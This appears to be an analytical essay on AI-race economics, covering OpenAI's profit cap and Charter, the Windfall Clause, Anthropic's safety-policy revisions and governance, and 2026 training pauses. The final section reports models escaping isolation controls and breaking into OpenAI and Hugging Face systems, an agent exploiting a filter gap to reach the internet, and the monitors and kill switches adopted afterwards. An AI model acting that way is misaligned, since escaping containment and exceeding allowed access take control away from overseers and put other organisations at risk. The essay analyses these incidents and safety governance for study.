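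The cap doesn't affect a choice whose possible returns are all below 100 times the investment. An investor who wants the highest expected return will choose a 10 percent chance of an 80-fold return over a certain 5-fold return, with or without a cap. But the cap reverses the choice between a certain 80-fold return and a 20 percent chance of a 1,000-fold return, because it lowers the gamble's expected return from 200-fold to 20-fold.

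In a race, the cap matters if it narrows the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing. The next table shows how much risk the investor would accept, again to raise the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent.

| Stake if the lab wins ($ billion) | Stake if it loses ($ billion) | Risk tolerance without a cap | Risk tolerance with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 200 | 20 | 14.1% | 11.8% |
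| 1,000 | 20 | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 11.8% | 0% |

In the fourth row, the cap takes away nine tenths of the prize, but the investor accepts the same risk as before because losing still means getting nothing. In the last row, even the losing lab passes the cap, so the investor gets $100 billion either way and has no reason to hurry. A profit cap therefore reduces risk-taking most when AGI would make several labs enormously valuable, and not at all in a winner-take-all race, where the temptation to take risks is greatest.

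### Why a cap may not slow a lab down

Investors don't run a lab from day to day, and the people who do may want to win for reasons that a profit cap doesn't affect. Euronews (2026) quotes Altman as saying that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and a profit cap doesn't limit that power. OpenAI's Charter gives a more respectable motive, that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society.

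OpenAI's nonprofit would have received any profits above the cap, and its board controlled the company. A board that wanted trillions of dollars for good causes could have been as keen to win as any shareholder. In Tan's model, sharing the prize slows a race by giving the follower a larger share, but OpenAI's cap would have given none of the excess to a losing lab.

An investor can also earn money from a lab in ways the cap doesn't cover. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that month that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". According to court exhibits that GeekWire examined, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling computing to a successful OpenAI than from its capped investment.

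The exhibits also contain evidence that OpenAI faced commercial pressure while the cap was in force. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's executives wanted to see that revenue before they invested again.

OpenAI's rivals Google, Meta and xAI had no profit cap, and Gan's calculations show that a lab that slows down alone gives most of the benefit to its competitors.

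A cap also makes it harder to raise money. Suppose the $1 billion stake has a 90 percent chance of becoming worthless, an 8 percent chance of growing 50-fold, a 1.5 percent chance of growing 200-fold and a 0.5 percent chance of growing 1,000-fold. Its expected value is $12 billion without a cap and $6 billion with one. The cap applies in only one case in fifty but halves the expected return, because much of a very risky investment's value comes from rare, huge successes. An investor who wants an expected return of at least ten times the money will go to a lab without a cap.

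### How the limit loosened

Microsoft was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Microsoft's cap became public in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. In January 2023, Microsoft's president had told its board to expect $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. That is about seven times the investment, compared with 100 times in the first round, and OpenAI had said the multiple would fall.

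But the $92 billion was not fixed. It would rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Even without inflation, four such increases bring it to $191 billion and ten bring it to $570 billion. Few companies grow 20 percent a year for long, so a cap that does may never take effect. (It does have one curious merit. An investor who is sure of reaching the cap, and would be content with 10 percent a year, gains by waiting.)

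David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that under the 2023 terms OpenAI would have to pay out $275 billion to meet everyone's target. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, or 2.2 percent of that total. This was 100 times the value the agreement put on the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed. The nonprofit would also get whatever was left after all the targets were met, but each yearly increase in investors' targets would reduce that remainder.

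In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure. Its first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. When it completed the change on 28 October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new shares as conventional equity, with all stockholders sharing proportionally in any increase in value.

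*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had received shares worth about $130 billion. The foundation's stake was 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft's was 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. By then, one 20 percent increase would have raised Microsoft's cap to about $110 billion. So OpenAI removed the cap at about the time it would have started to cost its largest investor money. A year later, OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, at which 27 percent would be worth nearly $340 billion, though Microsoft's share will have shrunk as OpenAI issued new stock.

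### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' replies

OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because the company could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Those who did invest had made it a condition that the structure change soon, the lawyers said. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI couldn't keep up, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission. Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

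OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which fits this account but doesn't prove it, since Anthropic's valuation was rising even faster and investors were eager for AI shares of every kind. The lawyers also complained more about the caps' complexity than their height. OpenAI had negotiated the caps one investor at a time, and a single cap for everyone might have been easier to sell. The argument also has no obvious limit, because a lab that must match its rivals' spending to protect its mission can use the same reasoning to drop almost any restraint its rivals lack.

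The fullest criticism is the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee. The coalition accepts that the outcome was much better than OpenAI's first plan, but objects that the public lost its right to all profits above the caps. Figures from the trial allow a rough estimate of that loss. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how much the nonprofit would get out of everything OpenAI ever paid its owners.

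| Total paid to all owners | 2023 terms | 2023 terms after ten yearly increases | 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 31 | 6 or less | 78 |
| 500 | 231 | 6 or less | 130 |
| 1,250 | 981 | 6 or less | 325 |
| 5,000 | 4,731 | 3,335 | 1,300 |

This assumes that every investor's cap rose by 20 percent a year, and it leaves out inflation, everyone who invested after January 2023 and any later dilution of the 26 percent. The nonprofit does better with the caps once the total passes about $363 billion on the original 2023 terms, or about $2.25 trillion after ten years of increases. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is a moderate success or takes a long time to pay out. But the cap was meant to share the proceeds of an extraordinary success, and in the last row the nonprofit gives up $2 trillion to $3.4 trillion.

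The nonprofit could recover some of this through a warrant, a right to more shares that takes effect if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI had not disclosed the number of shares when the coalition wrote. The coalition worries that the deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed. This effect is probably small, because a tenfold rise requires growth of about 17 percent a year over 15 years and about 18 percent over 14. A one-year pause for safety would therefore seldom determine whether the shares reach the target. A pause could matter much more near the deadline if the share value were just short of the target.

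The attorneys general tried to protect safety without shrinking the prize. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists their conditions. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit keeps a safety committee that can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. If directors do consider only the mission, the size of the prize shouldn't affect their safety and security decisions at all, which is more than a cap could achieve. But none of the listed conditions clearly covers how fast OpenAI does its research or how much computing it buys, which are the choices that determine speed in models of a race.

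Critics also doubt that the directors will follow the rule. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the change took effect. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who left. Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss him, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board, and Altman returned within days. The purple box had put the mission ahead of the investors' money, but it couldn't prevent the staff and computing from going elsewhere.

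Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI was free to loosen its limits. When OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that capped profits would have been acceptable, he answered that "it depends on how high the cap is" (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

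### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter contains a more radical way to limit a race. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. In 2019 OpenAI told its investors that it would merge with such a project even if the investors got nothing.

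If a profit cap fails, the laggard in a winner-take-all race can still join the leader. It then no longer has a reason to gamble, and the leader no longer has to hurry to stay ahead of it. Removing one rival can help a lot even if others remain, as it does in Gan's model, but a leader that also received OpenAI's computing power could move faster than the model assumes.

The promise is weak because OpenAI decides when it applies. OpenAI has to judge that a competitor shares its values, takes safety seriously and is likely to succeed soon, and a lab that wants to keep racing can dispute any of the three. The promise was also much easier to make in 2018, when AGI seemed distant and OpenAI had no outside shareholders. To keep it now, OpenAI would have to tell shareholders with more than $1 trillion of its stock that it would stop competing to build AGI.

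OpenAI's agreements of October 2025 kept the Charter but bound the company to it only loosely. OpenAI committed to Delaware that it would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter and refers to it as describing those principles. Not For Private Gain considers the commitment an important concession but notes that it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. It is also unclear whether a decision to help a rival would count as a safety decision, in which case the directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders. Otherwise, they could weigh that cost against the mission.

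Six months later OpenAI published a new set of principles without the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The plan is for labs to wait together, but it doesn't specify what would trigger the wait, and OpenAI doesn't commit to letting someone else finish first. OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which contains the promise and was still on its website in June 2026.

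### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large compared with the world economy. The share donated would rise with the profits. A company that never earned such sums would pay nothing, so signing would cost little at the time and could win it goodwill immediately.

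In an example with invented rates, a company that has signed the clause donates 20 percent of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output. If world output is $120 trillion a year, that threshold is $1.2 trillion, and a lab that earned the $4 trillion a year that Son expects from superintelligence would donate $560 billion and keep $3.44 trillion. OpenAI's cap depended on how much each investor had put in, and investors kept nothing above it. The clause depends on the company's total profit and leaves it most of the gain, so it should put off fewer investors.

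For the same reason, the clause would do less to slow a race. Even if the donation took half the prize, a lab with a prize of 1,000 and a stand-alone value of 200 would lower its risk tolerance only from 12.5 to 10 percent. In a winner-take-all race, the clause would make no more difference than the cap. It is mainly a plan for distributing the money afterwards, and would do more to make the result of a race fairer than to make the race safer. It might still help indirectly, because a government or rival that expected a share of the winner's profits would have less reason to fear losing, provided it trusted the winner to pay. But a company rich enough to owe such a donation might also be powerful enough to refuse, or could keep its reported profit low by spending the money on more data centres.

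No frontier lab appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's profit cap came closest, but since October 2025 the public's claim on OpenAI's profits has consisted of the Foundation's shares and warrant. In his 2026 principles, Altman still wants AI to bring prosperity to everyone, but he expects that prosperity to come from cheap and widely available AI, and he suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models to share the gains.

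## Anthropic's safety commitments on the way to the stock market

In 2023 Anthropic tried to limit the danger directly by promising to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. Unlike OpenAI, it has never capped its investors' profits. In February 2026 it replaced its 2023 promise with one that depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is, and nine months later it sold shares to the public.

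### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Contrary Research reports that Dario Amodei resigned at the end of 2020 and that his sister Daniela and 13 other researchers later followed him to the new company. It quotes the founders explaining that they all believed models would keep improving with more compute, but that compute alone would not give the models good values.

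Anthropic chose to build large models, though those beliefs could equally have been a reason to avoid them. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A lab without such models can't study either. Anthropic adds in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have careful developers at the frontier than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". This reasoning resembles Tan's saviour premium, because a lab that trusts itself more than its rivals has more reason to be first when it thinks AGI is more dangerous.

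Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but initially held it back from sale and used it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when, according to the company, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

A month later, TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic was showing investors. The company hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years, and planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest at the time. It told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

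This view makes a place in the leading group extremely valuable, though it isn't quite a belief in winner-take-all, since the group could include several companies. A lab that expected to be worth very little outside the group would accept nearly as much risk to get in as it would in a winner-take-all race.

Anthropic wrote the document to raise money, so it had an incentive to make the race sound urgent. The prediction is about models built after 2026, so nobody can check it yet. So far the leaders have kept changing places, and Anthropic started well behind OpenAI.

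### What Anthropic promised and how it changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, belonged at level 3 and needed tighter security and better protection against misuse. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It could imagine loosening this rule only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

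| Version | Latest valuation | If safeguards weren't ready | When rivals could change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | About $4 billion | Pause training or delay release | In an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | About $18 billion | Use equally good interim measures, or else pause | If a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without similar safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | $61.5 billion | As in 2.0, with a narrower security standard | As in 2.0 |
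| 3.0, February 2026 | $380 billion | Delay if Anthropic leads and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Whenever Anthropic has no significant lead |

Anthropic presented version 2.0 as a more flexible policy based on experience. In a footnote, it added that if another developer went ahead without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the American government to regulate. Version 2.1, in March 2025, mainly clarified which capabilities would require safeguards beyond level 3.

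Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the company's original promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

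The largest change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argued in the introduction that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new promise is in an appendix on competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant, and that it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

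One reason Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the risk was real. It also said that governments had done less than it hoped, and that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels, such as protecting its models from the most capable states. Anthropic could have made those requirements easier and kept the promise in name, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

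The same revision that weakened Anthropic's commitment to stop also required it to explain itself more. The company now publishes a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts review some of those reports. It also lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, separately from what it will do alone. Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by July 2026.

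### Whether stopping alone would make things worse

Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In Gan's model, a lone slowdown makes everyone safer, though the lab that slows down is worse off. But Gan assumes that all labs are equally dangerous at the same speed, so Anthropic could still be right if it is much safer than its rivals, or if its presence at the frontier makes them safer. Its argument for the 2026 policy therefore depends on the same belief as its argument for building frontier models at all.

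Anthropic's 2026 rule commits it to delay when it has a significant lead, which is when delay hurts it least, because a lab far ahead can wait and still reach AGI first. Delay also does the most good then, since the leader's models are the most likely to determine the outcome, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if three evenly matched labs all adopted the rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to stop, however dangerous their models became. If all three had kept to the 2023 rule, each would have stopped when its own safeguards were no longer adequate.

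The other labs never copied Anthropic's 2023 rule in full, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is close to Anthropic's 2024 footnote. Once two labs have such a clause, either can cite the other's behaviour to justify relaxing its own requirements.

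### Who could order Anthropic to stop

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI has been since 2025. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company must balance this purpose with the interests of shareholders and of the people its conduct affects. This legal form protects directors from investors who sue because a safety decision cost them money. It does much less to make directors choose safety, because only shareholders can sue over the balance and Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in striking it.

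Control of the board matters more. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
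| F | The seven founders' joint company | 50.1% of votes on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, so a larger potential payoff shouldn't tempt them to accept more risk. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the chair is Neil Shah, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, who once ran the Federal Reserve, the security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

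The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders can elect the other three, so in principle the trust could replace most of the board with people who want to slow down. But for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate, or its decision to dismiss the director without cause, and put the matter to a staff vote. If the founders and the trust disagreed about a pause, each might be sure of three directors, and the employees could decide who held the seventh seat.

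Class E stock pays employees nothing, but many of them also own ordinary shares, whose price would probably fall during a long pause. Like the founders, they may care more about the mission than about their shares. Still, Altman's quick return to OpenAI in 2023 is a discouraging precedent. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's employees revolted against Altman's dismissal and that most of the directors responsible for it then left.

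The trust's other powers are harder to judge. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported before the listing that the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the trust agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't see what it would take for shareholders to dissolve the trust.

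Neither the board nor the trust prevented the 2026 rewrite. Under version 2.2, the board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust. Perhaps Anthropic's reasons convinced both bodies, or perhaps the two bodies were a weak check on the company.

Outside shareholders have little direct power to make Anthropic hurry. If the founders vote together, outside shareholders can't elect any directors. Pressure from the market would have to come through the share price, which affects what employees earn and how cheaply Anthropic can raise money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

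### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and revenue

About 90 pages of the October prospectus describe risks. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Anthropic also tells investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its safety research. It says that as the models get better at hiding their aims, the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

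Anthropic writes in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. But *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also concedes that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause in that situation, which the prospectus presents as a risk for shareholders to consider before they buy.

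Commentators disagree about how frank Anthropic's prospectus is about risk. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, treats misaligned models as an ordinary business problem and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The State of AI notes that a company is legally liable for what it writes in a prospectus, unlike in a blog post. But companies are mainly held liable for leaving risks out, so their lawyers have good reason to include them, and a long list is poor evidence of how a company will behave.

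Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. One limit on use has already been expensive. Anthropic refused to allow the American government every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns shareholders that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or avoid buying.

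A pause would also be expensive because Anthropic would still have to pay for computing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had committed $895.4 billion to computing by early November, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Mills reports that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. If a delayed model had kept third-quarter revenue at the second-quarter level, Anthropic would have lost $5.4 billion, more than five times its yearly run rate at the start of 2025.

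The $30 trillion market that Karpf mentions dates from August, two months before the filing, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to give investors a figure above $30 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*. Analysts told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, that the figure was as much marketing as maths. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic predicts in its October prospectus that AI will change every sector of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did. Like SpaceX's estimate, the $30 trillion figure covers the whole market and doesn't show how much of it depends on arriving first.

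### Whether the prize weakened the promises

Anthropic's valuation rose more than ninetyfold between the first and third versions of the policy. Over the same period, the company gave itself increasing room to proceed because of competition. It loosened its security standard just before having to meet it, and dropped its promise to pause when a pause had become very costly. One would expect this pattern if the growing potential payoff were weakening Anthropic's commitments.

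But the timing fits both explanations, because the models also became much more capable in those years. Anthropic wrote the policy before it had to follow the difficult parts. A company usually discovers that a rule is unworkable when it tries to follow it, which is also when following it becomes expensive.

A higher valuation also doesn't necessarily mean a larger prize for winning the AGI race. If Anthropic's present business would survive losing the race, its growth should have made the company more careful. But if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it builds self-improving AI, having a large business gives it little reason to be careful.

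Anthropic's defenders can reply that a laboratory without revenue couldn't fund the study of frontier models, and that Anthropic has real influence. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI credits policies like Anthropic's with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws will bind labs that would never have made the promise themselves. But Coxon, a former employee who joined in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

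The dispute with the government is good evidence that Anthropic will still give up money for a principle. It peaked in the same month as the policy rewrite, so a general loss of nerve is a poor explanation for the rewrite. In April 2026 Anthropic also limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The dispute and the restriction both cost Anthropic sales, though it lacked the computing power to serve everyone anyway. Neither required Anthropic to slow its research, the sacrifice that matters most in a race.

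A better test would be a decision to delay training a stronger model while Anthropic was ahead. The 2026 policy may already require such a delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and Karpf thought Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Anthropic may sincerely believe that its lead is too small. But it judges the size of its own lead, and its judgment would be more credible if it had said in advance how many months count as a significant lead. If its lead passed that number and it still didn't slow down, the claim that it had only corrected an unworkable rule would be hard to defend.

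Outsiders may soon have better evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like its employees have. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

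With that much access, METR could learn things that policy texts don't show, such as whether safety staff had asked for more time before a release and been refused, and whether managers privately thought the risk was higher than the company's published reports suggested. It might also learn how large a lead managers thought they had when they decided not to wait. The records would support Anthropic's account if they showed that it had delayed launches because of safety staff's objections, and its critics if they showed that it had overridden those objections to keep launch dates.

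According to Mowshowitz, embedded evaluators are also the only part of Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier that Anthropic will carry out on its own. They barely slow Anthropic, but if it slowed down alone, it could lose the prize. The comparison with banks overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop. METR can publish what it finds, but Anthropic still decides whether to stop.

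## OpenAI's pauses of 2026 and the conditions for stopping together

Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to delay only when it has a significant lead. OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Both pauses were short and followed failures to contain its own models.

### Two weeks in the summer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had turned down some of their safeguards to do so. The models got past the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in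 the company's safety policy.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. It also continued some work on Astra where that work met new security rules, and it moved safety research to the more secure systems first.

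OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't say how long the delays were. Automated systems now monitor all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

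Monitoring could slow OpenAI as much as the pauses did. If monitoring made all of a lab's research take a fifth more computing, the lab could do about 17 percent less research with the same chips. In Gan's model, that would delay a racing lab by roughly a month. The true delay is probably smaller, because only part of OpenAI's research computing needs this monitoring.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. This reversed the two labs' roles, since Anthropic had called for a global pause in June. But by 2 September, Anthropic had also temporarily paused some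 advanced training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent doing a search task during training found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it stopped that training run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. By that wording, work on weaker models could continue. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a system for stopping the model had failed.

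The wider pause became public about five days later, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China. On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which does not limit the speed of AI development.

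OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers around it. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

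OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a lab should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the lab would produce a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards this standard, so it could resume training three days later without fully meeting it.

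### What the September pause cost

In Gan's model, a month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.078. If OpenAI was one of three equal labs and fell eleven days behind, its chance of winning dropped from 33.3 to 32.7 percent, a loss of $6 billion for every $1 trillion the prize is worth. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how large the prize is or how much a lead improves the odds. If a year's lead multiplied the odds by 10 instead of about 2.5, the loss would be $15 billion per $1 trillion.

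The estimate also assumes that OpenAI lost the full eleven days, but most of the training seems to have stopped some days after 20 September, and researchers could do other work in the meantime. The money spent on idle staff and chips was probably less than the loss in the illustration. OpenAI's operating costs were about $23.5 billion in the third quarter, or $2.8 billion for eleven days, and only part of that paid for training its most capable models.

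A longer pause would reduce the lab's chance of winning much more. The last column of the next table gives the relative increase in the chance of avoiding catastrophe needed to offset the lab's lower chance of winning. It assumes, as in Gan's main case, that the prize is three times the lab's stand-alone value, and it leaves out discounting.

| Length of a pause by one lab | Chance of winning afterwards | Loss per $1 trillion of prize | Rise in the chance of avoiding catastrophe that makes up for it |
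|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 32.7% | $6 billion | 0.9% |
| 1 month | 31.7% | $16 billion | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 24.2% | $92 billion | 16% |
| 1 year | 16.9% | $164 billion | 33% |
| 2 years | 7.6% | $257 billion | 63% |

A year's pause by one lab alone would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a third, for example from 60 to 80 percent. A lab that already put that chance above about 75 percent couldn't gain from pausing alone for a year, even if the pause removed all the danger.

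### What short pauses show about risk tolerance

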